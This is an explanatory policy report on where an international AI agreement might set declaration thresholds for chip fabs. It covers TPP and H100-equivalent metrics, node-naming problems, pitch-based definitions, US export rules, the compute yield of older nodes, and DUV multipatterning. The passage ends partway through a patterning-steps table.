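# Technical thresholds for declaring AI chip production capacity

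## How AI chips are made and what a declaration would cover

An AI chip is a processor designed mainly for training or running AI models. Common examples are the graphics processors (GPUs) that Nvidia sells to data centers and the tensor processing units (TPUs) that Google designs for its own data centers. Training a leading model takes thousands of these chips, so some proposals for an international agreement on AI start with finding existing chips, tracking new ones from the factory, and checking what their owners do with them. Such an agreement needs a rule about factories, such as a *declaration threshold*, the level of capability or output above which a state must report a chip plant.

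No such agreement is in force. The most detailed draft so far is in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for their agreement does not exist yet. Their draft covers chip plants but leaves the definition of that term to an unwritten annex.

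Monitoring chip factories is one way to track AI computing, even though the computing itself happens in data centers. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, give several reasons for tracking chips rather than searching for secret data centers. Software increasingly lets many small data centers act as one large one, and a covert data center may be hard to spot. Chips are also closer to the activity that an agreement would regulate, and few companies make them.

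### From wafer to finished chip

Production begins with a wafer, a thin disc of silicon. A plant called a fab builds transistors and wiring on the wafer layer by layer, using light to print the patterns. A saw later cuts the wafer into individual chips, called dies. For an AI chip, the first product is the logic die, which does the arithmetic. Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon send their designs to a foundry, a company that makes chips to other companies' designs. For AI chips, the foundry is nearly always TSMC of Taiwan.

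Foundries name each manufacturing generation, or process node, in nanometers. A smaller number means a newer process, but the name no longer matches any measured dimension. According to the research group Epoch AI, Google's sixth TPU and Amazon's Trainium2 are made at 5 nm, Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell GPUs on TSMC's 4N and 4NP processes (refinements of 5 nm), and Google's seventh TPU at 3 nm. Epoch AI estimates that about 16 weeks pass between making the logic die and shipping the finished chip.

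Most wafers from these lines are not for AI. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) estimates that the four designers accounted for only about 11% of the world's leading-edge logic wafers in 2024 and 2025; phones, PCs and networking equipment took much of the rest. The estimate leaves out other designers of AI chips, including the Chinese ones, so the true AI share was somewhat higher. It has probably risen since, because Nvidia's Rubin generation moves to 3 nm. But AI chips still share these lines with other products. TSMC's 3 nm and 5 nm lines ran at full capacity in the second quarter of 2026, and The Tribune's *TSMCs global foundry market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026) attributes the company's sales both to AI servers and to Apple's stockpiling before an iPhone launch.

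Car chips brought in 4% of TSMC's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, compared with 21% for smartphones and 68% for "high-performance computing", according to Toyo Keizai's *半導体TSMCの売上高が予想上限を超え､10～12月期も2桁増収へ…AI需要は｢減速の兆しなし｣* (2026). The last category is broader than AI, according to Market Business News' *TSMC forecasts another sales jump after profit rises 68.7%*, so 68% is not the AI share. The percentages also cover all of TSMC's processes, including old ones.

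The second component is memory, which comes from different companies. DRAM is the ordinary working memory of computers and phones. To make high-bandwidth memory (HBM), a manufacturer stacks several DRAM dies on a base die and connects them with through-silicon vias (TSVs), vertical wires through the silicon. The stack sits beside the processor and feeds it data much faster than ordinary memory could. Nvidia's B300 carries 288 GB of HBM, about twice as much as the earlier H200. Epoch AI estimates that by the end of 2025, HBM made up about two-thirds of the four designers' spending on components.

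Almost all HBM goes into AI chips, but the DRAM lines used to make it can also make memory for other uses. In mid-2026, the Korean memory maker SK hynix was late with its newest HBM, and the market analysts at TrendForce concluded that it had moved some of the capacity to DDR5, a server memory, and LPDDR5, the low-power type that phones use (Kwon, 2026, *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석*).

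Next, a packaging plant joins the logic die to the memory. Ordinary packaging cannot fit enough wires between them. In 2.5D packaging, the dies lie side by side on an interposer, a thin slice of silicon with very dense wiring, or over small silicon bridges. TSMC's version is CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate), and it happens roughly eight weeks before shipment. Epoch AI estimates that the four designers took more than 90% of the world's CoWoS capacity in 2025; its other analysis gives 80–85% after TSMC's expansion that year. On either estimate, CoWoS lines mostly package AI chips. Some 2.5D packaging also happens outside TSMC. TrendForce's *AI Ignites Chip Arms Race for Advanced Capacity* (2026) describes overflow orders going to Intel, which uses silicon bridges, and to SPIL and Amkor. SPIL and Amkor are OSATs (outsourced semiconductor assembly and test companies), contractors that package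 and test finished dies, and they also serve makers of phone and car chips.

The manufacturer tests dies while they are still on the wafer, to avoid attaching scarce HBM to a defective processor, and then tests the finished package. The share that works is the yield. Another company then typically mounts the chips in servers. On the test floor, inspectors can count whole chips one at a time, which they can't do at the earlier steps. A logic fab can count the wafers it starts, but only the test results show how many AI chips came out.

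### How few companies do this

Revenue shares roughly indicate how many companies an agreement would have to deal with. TSMC's share of the foundry business comes from *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (Focus Taiwan, 2026), the HBM shares from *Samsung Narrows SK hynix’s HBM Revenue Lead as Share Reaches 33%* (EconoTimes, 2026), and the DRAM shares from *Samsung retains top spots in global DRAM market in Q3* (The Korea Times, 2026).

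| Product | Quarter | Share of world revenue | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Foundry work, all nodes | Q2 2026 | TSMC 72.5%, Samsung 5.9%, SMIC 5.4% | Focus Taiwan, The Tribune |
| HBM | Q2 2026 | SK hynix 50%, Samsung 33%, Micron 18% (rounded) | EconoTimes |
| DRAM of all kinds | Q3 2026 | Samsung 38%, SK hynix 29%, Micron 21%, CXMT 9% | The Korea Times |

The foundry row understates TSMC's position in AI chips because it includes older processes. On advanced nodes alone, TSMC's share is about 90%. Further up the supply chain, the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest patterns.

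Scher and colleagues conclude from figures like these that monitoring existing production is "quite feasible". They estimate that only two or three plants support the 5 nm generation, which was then used to make most AI chips. That number will change as production moves to newer generations and TSMC builds more plants. In the third quarter of 2026 TSMC earned more from 3 nm (33% of wafer revenue) than from 5 nm (28%), and Toyo Keizai reports that the company is building about 20 fabs worldwide.

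The small numbers in the table deserve as much attention as the large ones. SMIC and CXMT, which make logic chips and DRAM respectively, are part of the Chinese domestic supply chain that Scher and colleagues mention as a caveat. Scher and colleagues also argue that the risk from existing chips depends on the absolute number that are unmonitored, not on their share of the total. The same argument applies to factories. A plant with 2% of world output could still supply many chips to a hidden data center, and a threshold that captures 98% of production might miss that plant.

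### Measuring a chip: TPP and the H100-equivalent

Chips differ so much in speed that counting them tells an inspector little about computing capacity. US export rules get around this with a measure called total processing performance (TPP). The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which writes those rules, rewrote the entry for advanced AI chips, numbered 3A090, in October 2023; Federal Register's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) carries the text. An exporter applying for a license must now state the TPP of the whole shipment, adding up the circuits one by one, according to the copy of the rules on CustomsMobile. So TPP already works as a unit of account, and the MIRI draft borrows it:

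TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is how many trillion multiply-accumulate operations the chip can do per second. In each operation, the chip multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total. The 2 is there because engineers count the multiplication and the addition separately. Bit length is the number of bits in each number the chip multiplies.

Take the H100, an Nvidia GPU from the Hopper generation, in its SXM version. The datasheet from NVIDIA lists 1,979 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, with an asterisk. The asterisk matters. In another edition of the datasheet, NVIDIA (2024) explains that starred figures assume sparsity, a trick by which the chip skips multiplications by zero, and that the speed without it is half as high. The formula allows only the non-sparse speed, so the figure to use is about 989 trillion, which makes 494.5 trillion multiply-accumulates.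 Then:

TPP = 2 × 494.5 × 16 = 15,824

Someone who forgot the asterisk would get twice that.

Multiplying by bit length keeps a chip from looking faster just because it works on shorter numbers. On 8-bit numbers, the same H100 does 1,979 trillion operations per second without sparsity, twice as many as before, but its TPP is almost unchanged at 15,832. On 64-bit numbers, which much scientific computing uses, it does only 67 trillion, for a TPP of 4,288. An annex would therefore still have to specify which format to use.

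One H100-equivalent is the capacity of one H100 SXM, which has a TPP of 15,824. Any other chip's capacity in H100-equivalents is its TPP divided by 15,824. The H100 also comes as a plug-in PCIe card with 1,513 trillion starred operations per second. Its TPP is 12,104, or about 0.76 H100-equivalents, almost a quarter less than the SXM version.

Neither unit measures memory, and neither does performance density, a companion measure in US rules that divides TPP by die area. Both H100s have 80 GB of memory, but the SXM version reads it at 3.35 TB per second and the PCIe card at 2 TB per second. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that such factors matter in training but consider them less important than operations per second. Their draft agreement would still require monitoring of any cluster above 16 H100-equivalents or 1,280 GB of memory, the total for 16 H100s. The draft gives no number for chip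 plants.

### Declaring, inspecting, capping

A state that joins an agreement could have three separate obligations for a chip plant. Declaring the plant means reporting its existence, location and activities. Admitting inspectors means giving foreigners access to a building that contains trade secrets. Accepting a cap means making fewer chips than customers want to buy. Each obligation is much more burdensome than the one before, so negotiators have no reason to set a single threshold for all three. For example, a fab that makes phone processors might be declared but never inspected or capped. The level above which inspectors may come, the *inspection threshold*, is usually higher than the declaration threshold.

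Whatever the duty, the rule also needs a test, which can be based on what a plant is able to make, what it actually makes, or how much it makes. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) shows that inspectors would gather different evidence for each. They would judge capability from the tools, since an EUV machine gives a good idea of what kind of chip the plant can build. To learn what the plant makes, they could take samples from the line midway through production. Floor area and the number of lithography machines put an upper limit on quantity, but a plant may run well below capacity.

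The owner of a 3 nm fab that makes only phone processors would have to declare it under a capability test but not under a product test. Under a test of AI chip output, its output would count as zero, although the plant may start tens of thousands of wafers a month. For HBM and CoWoS lines, the capability and product tests give nearly the same result, because almost nobody uses those lines for anything but AI. The choice of test determines whether logic fabs, ordinary DRAM plants and general packaging contractors must be declared.

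### Article VI of the MIRI draft

Article VI of the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would have an inspectorate, the Coalition Technical Body, monitor chip production. It would watch plants "producing or potentially producing" AI chips and relevant hardware, and track each new chip through sale and transfer to installation in a declared data center. Monitoring would start with HBM and logic fabrication and continue through testing, packaging, and assembly. According to a bracketed note, an annex would have to specify the activities covered, the definitions, and the monitoring methods.

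Where tracking is not feasible or not in place, production of AI chips stops until the Technical Body accepts the arrangements. A further paragraph allows the Executive Council, which at first consists of the United States and China, to limit the total number of AI chips made each year. The limit is meant to address the risk of breakout, in which a party builds up spare capacity, leaves the agreement and races ahead. It would leave room for replacing old chips and for modest growth.

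The article needs a threshold because of the word "potentially". Without that word, it would cover only the few plants that make AI chips today. A logic line can switch customers with few other changes, and Epoch AI judges that AI chip designers could get more leading-edge wafers by outbidding other buyers, without waiting for a new fab. A rule limited to actual producers would cover a line only after it had switched. Since about 16 weeks pass between the logic die and shipment, inspectors would then have at most four months before the chips shipped, and less if the owner did not disclose the switch. Memory has the same problem. If SK hynix can convert HBM capacity to ordinary DRAM, other DRAM capacity can presumably be converted to HBM, given time and the right equipment.

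Including the word "potentially" makes it hard to say where the list ends. The draft classes every chip made at 28 nm or below as advanced, and an annex that used this definition for "potentially" would cover a large part of the industry, including car chips. Scher and colleagues expect little spillover onto other products, because AI chips are easy to recognize by their large HBM capacity and their circuits for matrix multiplication. That is fair for finished chips, but at the logic fab the HBM has not yet been added. In discussing the alternative of banning AI chip production, they also accept that someone would still have to check that the remaining plants make only other chips. A plant can hardly prove that it makes no AI chips without some form of monitoring, so even a fab that makes none needs a place in the system.

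Article VI of the draft also refers to plants "determined to be" producing or potentially producing AI chips without naming who makes that finding, and it does not require states to list their plants. The rules for data centers are much more exact. Within 120 days, each party must hand over a register of its chip clusters, with locations, quantities and serial numbers where available, and must update it every 90 days. A declaration threshold in the annex would make the rules for plants similarly clear. The owner of a fab could compare its process, products and output with the published threshold and know whether to report before any inspector had formed a view.

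## Defining an advanced logic process

Fab owners can make that comparison only if the annex describes a process in terms that an engineer can measure. "Every logic fab at 7 nm or below" doesn't do this, because the 7 doesn't refer to any dimension of the chip. Node names originally gave the length of the transistor's gate, the electrode that switches it on and off. An analysis on SemiWiki, a website about the chip industry, found that Intel's and TSMC's node names matched their gate lengths down to 500 nm. From 500 to 32 nm the gate was shorter than the name implied, and it has been longer since the industry changed the shape of its transistors.

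EDACafe (2020) traces this history through the International Roadmap for Devices and Systems (IRDS), a technical forecast from IEEE, the engineers' association. In the 1990s, companies under marketing pressure named nodes after the average of the gate length and the half-pitch, which is half the distance from one line to the next. Some companies later went back to using the gate length alone, and eventually the number in each name was simply 70% of the previous one. Multiplying 14 by 0.7 repeatedly gives roughly 10, 7, 5 and 3. IEEE's *The International Roadmap for Devices and Systems* (2020) includes a chart titled "Industry unrealistic node nomenclature".

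A treaty threshold based on process names would let companies decide whether they fall under it. According to WikiChip's *16 nm*, TSMC's "12 nm" process is an enhanced version of its 16 nm process. A threshold of "14 nm or below" would cover the enhanced version but not the original. In 2021, Intel named the newest version of its 10 nm process Intel 7. Under a 7 nm threshold, the fabs running that process would have become declarable when Intel announced the name.

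### What an engineer can measure

Designers assemble logic circuits from small ready-made blocks called standard cells, so the size of a cell is a fair guide to how much logic fits on a chip. SemiWiki explains that a cell's width depends on the gate pitch, the distance from one transistor gate to the next. Its height is the metal pitch, the distance between neighboring wires in the densest wiring layer, multiplied by the number of wiring tracks in the cell. Gate pitch times metal pitch therefore gives an area, in square nanometers, that shrinks as a process gets denser.

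ASML, the lithography company, turned the same two pitches into one number that resembles a node name. SemiWiki's *The 2016 Leading Edge Semiconductor Landscape* gives the formula:

Standard node = 0.14 × (half the gate pitch × half the metal pitch)^0.67

TSMC's 16 nm process has a gate pitch of 90 nm and a metal pitch of 64 nm. The half-pitches are 45 nm and 32 nm, and their product is 1,440. The formula then gives 18.3 nm, the value SemiWiki reports. The table applies the same calculation to other processes. The pitches come from the companies' conference papers and from laboratories that cut chips open. Pitches for processes at 5 nm and below may be off by a nanometer or two.

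| Process | Gate pitch (nm) | Metal pitch (nm) | Product (nm²) | Standard node (nm) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TSMC 16 nm | 90 | 64 | 5,760 | 18.3 |
| Samsung 14 nm | 78 | 64 | 4,992 | 16.6 |
| Intel 14 nm | 70 | 52 | 3,640 | 13.4 |
| TSMC 7 nm | 57 | 40 | 2,280 | 9.8 |
| Samsung 7 nm | 54 | 36 | 1,944 | 8.8 |
| Intel 10 nm | 54 | 36 | 1,944 | 8.8 |
| Samsung 5 nm | 54 | 36 | 1,944 | 8.8 |
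| TSMC 5 nm | 51 | 28 | 1,428 | 7.2 |
| Intel 3 | 50 | 30 | 1,500 | 7.4 |
| TSMC 3 nm | 48 | 23 | 1,104 | 6.0 |

Intel's 10 nm process has tighter pitches than TSMC's 7 nm process, and Intel's "3" process is about level with TSMC's 5 nm, not its 3 nm. Experts who rely on public information also disagree. The roadmap that EDACafe describes gives 36 nm as the smallest metal pitch in any logic product shipped in 2020, but the estimate for TSMC's 5 nm process, which went into phones that autumn, is 28 nm. An inspector with a sample could settle that disagreement in about an afternoon.

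To measure the spacing of gates and wires, an inspector would cut through a die and photograph the cross-section with an electron microscope. Gates and wires repeat at regular intervals across the whole chip, so their spacing is hard to hide or dispute. Fabs also check line spacing on their own wafers throughout production, and inspectors could ask for those records. They could measure chips sold on the open market without visiting the plant.

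Pitches alone don't determine transistor density. Samsung's 5 nm process has the same two pitches as its 7 nm process but fits more transistors into the same area, mainly because its cells are shorter. To compare foundries fairly, SemiWiki's *Leading Edge Logic Comparison* (2018) also had to count the tracks in each cell and the dummy gates that separate one cell from the next.

Transistor density, usually given in millions per square millimeter, includes all of these effects but is harder to measure. Engineers normally calculate it from reference cells such as a simple NAND gate and a flip-flop (a circuit that stores one bit). By that method, TSMC's 7 nm process reaches about 91 million. Nvidia's A100, which is made on that process, averages about 66 million because on-chip memory and input/output circuits take up more room. Inspectors would need the cell layouts from the foundry or the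 transistor count from the designer, and checking either would take a lot of work.

Even a foundry's own density figures can differ depending on how density is measured. *TSMC's A14 1.4nm-class node is ready for chip design* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reproduces TSMC's comparison of its N2P process with and without NanoFlex, a feature that lets designers mix different cells. With NanoFlex, the density of transistors as drawn in the design rises by 11%, but the density of logic on the finished silicon doesn't rise. An annex that specifies only "transistors per square millimeter" would let the foundry choose either measure.

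Transistor shape is the easiest property to verify, because one microscope image is enough to tell a planar transistor from a non-planar one. In a planar transistor, current flows through a flat channel under the gate. Non-planar transistors include FinFETs, in which the channel is a thin upright fin with the gate wrapped around three sides, and the gate-all-around transistors used in the newest processes, in which the gate surrounds the channel on all sides.

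All of these tests show what a fab has made. Its machines are better evidence of what it could make, but US experience suggests that they are a poor basis for a legal definition. In October 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tried to describe the equipment specific to advanced chips. According to comments in its *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023), a control on tungsten deposition also covered tools that fabs had used at 90 nm for more than two decades, and a control on cobalt deposition covered tools for 65 nm. BIS narrowed the tungsten control, dropped the cobalt one, and replaced "capable of" with "designed for" in many other entries. A fab can also print finer lines with older lithography machines by printing a layer in several passes, a technique called multipatterning.

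### The US line at 16/14 nm

The August 2026 version of the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Definitions of Terms* counts a logic chip as an "advanced-node integrated circuit" if it has non-planar transistors or if its production node is "16/14 nanometers or less". Separate criteria apply to memory chips.

The node half of this definition has the weakness described above. When a commenter objected that "technology node" has no consistent technical meaning, BIS agreed and tied the term to a chart of node ranges in the 2016 edition of the IRDS roadmap. IRDS's *More Moore White Paper* (2016), which contains the chart, says that companies have not agreed on how to name nodes. But it also describes each generation by its gate pitch and metal pitch, in a notation that would make TSMC's 16 nm process P90M64. A lawyer can therefore convert a node label into dimensions, but only by using a forecast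 that is now ten years old.

The transistor criterion largely determines which processes count as advanced. TSMC and Samsung introduced fins at 16 and 14 nm, so for them it gives almost the same result as the node-size criterion. Intel introduced fins one generation earlier, at 22 nm, so chips from that process count as advanced under the US rule even though 22 nm is well above 16 nm.

*GlobalFoundries VP details FDX Fusion technology* (Shilov) describes a process with planar transistors and "8nm-class" logic density, which the American foundry GlobalFoundries plans to put into commercial production in 2028. The company wants to sell the process for radios, car radar and small embedded processors, and the executive interviewed says it isn't aimed at data-center CPUs. Still, a planar process that dense could produce a respectable AI chip. The shape test alone would exempt a fab using this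 process, and whether the node test covers the fab would depend on which generation in the 2016 chart the process was matched with.

BIS wrote the definition to keep certain goods away from Chinese fabs. It argues that advanced chips help China build weapons and military AI, so it requires a license to ship any item under US jurisdiction to a plant in China or Macau that makes advanced-node chips. If a facility has even one advanced line, the requirement covers everything sent there for making chips. Packaging and testing don't count as production for this purpose unless they change the chip's technology level, so negotiators can't use the definition to decide which packaging plants to list.

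Under this system, the seller has to work out what the buyer's fab makes. Several commenters asked BIS to publish a list of the fabs in question, and one warned that unsure sellers would abandon lawful deals. BIS replied that it names companies when it identifies them, but that its list would never be complete. Under a treaty, the duty would fall on the fab's owner, who knows its pitches exactly. It would still be worth copying the US rule that requires a license for chipmaking equipment, materials and related technology when the seller doesn't know whether a Chinese fab makes advanced chips. An agreement could similarly treat a fab as advanced if its owner won't document the process.

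Another advantage of the 16/14 nm line is that the industry already uses it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) sets out checks for foundries and OSATs, and the related definitions classify logic dies by the same two criteria, 16/14 nm or non-planar. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) describes a later rule, in force since November 2026, that requires chip fabricators and packagers to get a license to transfer certain advanced chips unless the US recognizes the designer. Any foundry that serves AI customers must therefore already know which of its products meet the US definition.

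### The 28 nm line

The MIRI draft sets a lower bar for "advanced computer chips" than BIS does, at 28 nm, because Scher and colleagues want to monitor AI chips everywhere, while BIS wants to slow one country's progress at the leading edge. Even quite poor chips matter under the draft's limit of 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities.

The processes between the two lines are mostly planar ones at 28, 22 and 20 nm. Many chips for ordinary electronics are made in this range, including the kinds of radio, radar and embedded chips that GlobalFoundries makes on its 22 nm-class planar process. TSMC's 20 nm process was planar but had the same 64 nm metal pitch as the 16 nm process that followed, so the US definition separates the two only because the 16 nm process has fins.

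US law also has a second threshold at 28 nm, in the rules on chip subsidies. eCFR's *Legacy semiconductor* classes logic of "the 28-nanometer generation or older" as legacy, meaning a planar transistor with a gate at least 28 nm long. A 28 nm fab is therefore old technology under the subsidy rules but advanced technology in the MIRI draft. If the annex said "below 28 nm" instead of "28 nm or below", it would exempt every 28 nm fab in the world. The subsidy rule also excludes all FinFET and gate-all-around chips from the legacy class. The exclusion is necessary because a FinFET's gate is longer than its node name suggests, so a test of gate length alone could class a modern chip as legacy.

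### How much computing an older fab can produce

Any threshold exempts the fabs that fall short of it, so its value depends on how many useful AI chips those fabs could make. Nvidia's products allow a rough calculation. TSMC made the V100 (2017) on its 12 nm process, the A100 (2020) on 7 nm, and the H100 (2022) on 4N. All three dies are close to the largest area that a lithography machine can print in one exposure, so differences in die size have little effect on the comparison.

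A standard 300 mm wafer has an area of about 70,700 mm². Rectangular dies don't fit neatly at the edge of a circle, and a common approximation for the number of whole dies subtracts the loss:

Dies per wafer = πd² / 4S − πd / √(2S)

Here d is the wafer diameter and S is the die area. For the V100, the formula gives 86.7 − 23.3, or about 63 dies. The table's figures for die area, transistor count, speed and power come from Nvidia's published specifications for the versions that plug into its servers, and the rest are calculated. The V100's TPP, for example, is 2 × 62.5 × 16 = 2,000.

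| | V100 | A100 | H100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TSMC process | 12 nm | 7 nm | 4N (5 nm class) |
| Die area (mm²) | 815 | 826 | 814 |
| Transistors (billions) | 21.1 | 54.2 | 80 |
| 16-bit speed (trillion operations per second) | 125 | 312 | 989 |
| TPP | 2,000 | 4,992 | 15,824 |
| H100-equivalents per chip | 0.13 | 0.32 | 1 |
| Whole dies per wafer | 63 | 62 | 63 |
| H100-equivalents per wafer | 8 | 20 | 63 |
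| Power per chip (watts) | 300 | 400 | 700 |
| Power per H100-equivalent (watts) | 2,370 | 1,270 | 700 |

These counts assume that every die works. Real yields are lower, especially on new processes, so the older lines do slightly better than the table shows. Nvidia also sells all three chips with some circuits switched off, which lets it use dies with small defects. The speeds in the table already exclude those circuits.

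A wafer of H100s provides about eight times as much computing power as a wafer of V100s. But the V100 was a 2017 design as well as a 12 nm chip, and someone evading the agreement today could use a newer design.

Transistor counts help separate the effect of the process from that of other improvements. From the V100 to the A100, the number of transistors on a die of about the same size rose by a factor of 2.6 and speed by a factor of 2.5, so the process accounts for practically the whole gain. TSMC had promised an even larger increase in density. The SemiWiki analysis of 2016 cites gains of 2.10 times from 16 to 10 nm and 1.63 times from 10 to 7 nm, or 3.4 times altogether. From the A100 to the H100, the number of transistors rose by a factor of only 1.5, while speed more than tripled. Nvidia had redesigned the circuits that multiply matrices to do twice as much in each clock cycle, and the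 chip also ran about 30% faster, partly because of the newer process. Over both steps, the process contributed a factor of about 3.8 and everything else a factor of about 2.1.

If a 12 nm chip had as much speed per transistor as the H100, a wafer would carry about 17 H100-equivalents, or 14 if the chip ran at the V100's slower clock speed. The same method gives between 32 and 42 for a 7 nm wafer. These figures are rough, because a designer can't simply copy a circuit onto an older process, and a 12 nm chip with more multiplying units than the V100 would draw more power.

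A 28 nm process fits about half as many transistors into the same area as a 16 or 12 nm process. A V100-style design would yield about 4 H100-equivalents per wafer, and a modern one perhaps 7. Google's first TPU, a 28 nm chip, supports the higher figure. It performed 92 trillion 8-bit operations per second on a die of at most 331 mm², which gives a TPP of 736 per chip and about 8 H100-equivalents per wafer. However, it had no HBM and could run trained models but not train them.

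### The price of using old chips

The most visible cost is electricity. Matching one H100 takes about eight V100s, which draw 2,370 watts instead of 700. Over a year of continuous use, the V100s would consume about 14,700 more kilowatt-hours, which costs about $1,200 at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour. Scher and colleagues put the price of 16 H100s at roughly $500,000 in 2025, or about $31,000 each, so the extra electricity would matter little to a government with a strong motive.

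Size is a bigger problem. Matching a cluster of 100,000 H100s would take almost 800,000 V100s, and the chips alone would draw about 240 megawatts, compared with 70 for the H100s. Each V100 also needs a place in a server and a network connection. Chips constantly exchange intermediate results during training, so splitting the work across eight times as many means more communication and more time spent waiting. Failures also become more frequent with more parts.

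HBM and packaging may be the tightest limits on making AI chips on older nodes. Matching the TPP of one H100 takes eight V100s, and therefore eight times as many 2.5D packages. It also takes about six times as many HBM stacks, since each V100 carries four and the H100 carries five. If inspectors already monitor HBM and packaging plants, a fab using an older node would need much more of the supplies they can see. Designs without HBM avoid this, but they are poorly suited to training large models.

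None of this protects an agreement against a small hidden project. Scher and colleagues would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP (floating-point operations, the individual calculations in a training run). If chips reach 40% of their peak speed and run for 90 days, about 325 H100-equivalents would be enough to reach that limit. That is about 2,600 V100s, which would take 41 wafers to make and draw under 800 kilowatts, little enough for an ordinary commercial building. A run the size of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that Scher and colleagues put at about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, would need about 160 wafers. Yield losses might double these wafer counts, but a fab can start tens of thousands of wafers in a month.

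### Where to put the line

A 7 nm threshold would cover nearly all of the plants that now make AI chips but would leave out every 16, 14 and 12 nm fab. One excluded fab processing 10,000 wafers a month could make V100s equivalent to 80,000 H100s each month, before yield losses. That is 5,000 times the amount the draft would allow outside monitoring. A 7 nm threshold is therefore hard to defend for declarations, although it might serve for inspections, since a 7 nm wafer carries at least two and a half times as much computing power as a 12 nm wafer.

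US policy already reflects this difference between a fab and its products. Under the limits BIS set for AI chips in October 2023, a chip with a TPP between 1,600 and 2,400 was controlled only if its performance density was 3.2 or more, according to Mondaq's *BIS Strengthens Export Controls Targeting China's Acquisition Of Semiconductor Equipment* (2023). The V100 has a TPP of 2,000 and a performance density of about 2.5, so it was exempt, but the Chinese fab that could have made it was still subject to controls.

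The case for 28 nm is that computing per wafer declines gradually. Halving it again, from 8 H100-equivalents to 4, means that the hidden training run needs about 80 wafers instead of 41, which is still a small share of a 28 nm fab's output. But the same argument applies to 40 nm and then to 65 nm, because no node is old enough to make a run of 10^24 FLOP impossible. With older nodes, the project needs more packages, memory stacks and engineers, but the list of plants also gets longer, mostly with plants that make chips for cars and radios.

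For a reporting-only duty, 16/14 nm is the better threshold, provided that the agreement also tracks HBM and packaging. Without that tracking, 28 nm is easier to justify, because inspectors could notice older AI chips only at the logic fab. In either case, the annex should avoid node names. It could require a declaration from any fab that makes logic with non-planar transistors, or with a gate pitch times metal pitch below 6,000 nm². That covers TSMC's 16 nm process, at 5,760 nm², and everything denser, and would almost certainly cover a dense planar process like the one GlobalFoundries plans. It would also include the few planar 20 nm lines, which the US definition leaves out. TSMC's 28 nm process, at roughly 10,500 nm², would be exempt, but negotiators could include it by raising the limit.

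## Fabs that reach advanced nodes without EUV lithography

A rule requiring declarations only from fabs with EUV scanners would miss SMIC, China's leading foundry. Export restrictions keep EUV scanners out of China, but SMIC has shipped 7 nm-class chips since 2022 using deep-ultraviolet (DUV) scanners, which also print ordinary chips in fabs around the world. This is the main reason not to adopt such a rule, although it would be easier to enforce than a rule about pitches. ASML makes all the EUV scanners, so negotiators could use its delivery records to find the fabs that have them.

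### What one exposure can print

A scanner shines light through a patterned mask and a lens onto a light-sensitive coating on the wafer, the resist. A formula called the Rayleigh criterion gives the finest pattern it can print:

Half-pitch = k1 × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

The numerical aperture (NA) measures how much light the lens collects. The factor k1 covers everything else, such as the resist and the illumination angle. Engineers can lower k1 with better techniques, but ASML gives 0.25 as the physical limit.

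The best DUV scanners use light with a wavelength of 193 nm and, according to ASML, reach an NA of 1.35. These immersion scanners fill the gap between lens and wafer with water, because the NA can't exceed 1 with air in the gap. The smallest possible half-pitch in a single exposure is therefore 0.25 × 193 ÷ 1.35 = 35.7 nm, a pitch of about 71 nm. Laser Focus World's *Production optical lithography equipment accomplishes the seemingly impossible* (2008) describes an ASML immersion scanner that printed 38 nm features in a single exposure, a pitch of 76 nm. Fabs want some margin for error, so in production they use single exposures only down to a pitch of about 80 nm.

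A single DUV exposure can print pitches down to roughly 80 nm. TSMC's 28 nm process, with a metal pitch of 90 nm, stays within that limit, but its 16 nm process, at 64 nm, does not. A process with gate and metal pitches of 80 nm would have a pitch product of 6,400 nm², so a declaration threshold of 6,000 nm² falls roughly where a fab can no longer print its densest layers in one DUV exposure.

Most EUV scanners have an NA of only 0.33, but their 13.5 nm wavelength more than compensates. At a comfortable k1 of 0.4, they print a pitch of about 33 nm in one exposure. A DUV scanner would need a k1 of 0.11 to print that pitch in one exposure, less than half the physical minimum.

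### Printing a layer in several passes

To get past the limit, a fab can print every second line first and the remaining lines afterwards. It etches the first set of lines into a hard layer under the resist, coats the wafer with new resist, and then prints and etches the second set. Engineers call this process litho-etch-litho-etch (LELE). Exposing the same resist twice wouldn't work, because the resist adds up the light from both exposures and the lines blur together.

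The difficulty is alignment, which engineers call overlay. If the second set of lines lands 3 nm to the left, the gap on one side of each line narrows by 3 nm. In a layer with 20 nm gaps, some neighboring wires will touch. Export rules make alignment harder for Chinese fabs. According to heise online's *China's #2 chipmaker reportedly starts 7nm production*, ASML may not sell China DUV scanners that align more accurately than 1.5 nm, while its best machines align to within 1 nm.

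Self-aligned double patterning (SADP) avoids most of this problem. The fab prints temporary ridges, called mandrels, at a pitch that one exposure can handle, such as 80 nm. It deposits a thin film over them and etches the film away everywhere except on their side walls. Then it removes the mandrels. Each mandrel leaves two thin walls, called spacers, so the pitch drops to 40 nm. The thickness of the film sets most of the spacing, and no second exposure has to line up with the first to place the lines. But the two spacers from each mandrel join at the ends to form a loop, so the fab needs another exposure to cut them into separate lines.

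In self-aligned quadruple patterning (SAQP), the fab uses the spacers as mandrels for a second round of spacers, which halves the pitch again. The table gives a simplified count of the steps for one layer. It treats coating, exposing and developing the resist as a single step, assumes one cutting exposure, and leaves out cleaning and measurement. The pitches are based on a scanner that prints a 76 nm pitch in one pass.

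| Method | Finest pitch in principle (nm) | Exposures | Process steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Single exposure | 76 | 1 | 3 |
| LELE | 38 | 2 | 5 |
| SADP | 38 | 2 | 8 |
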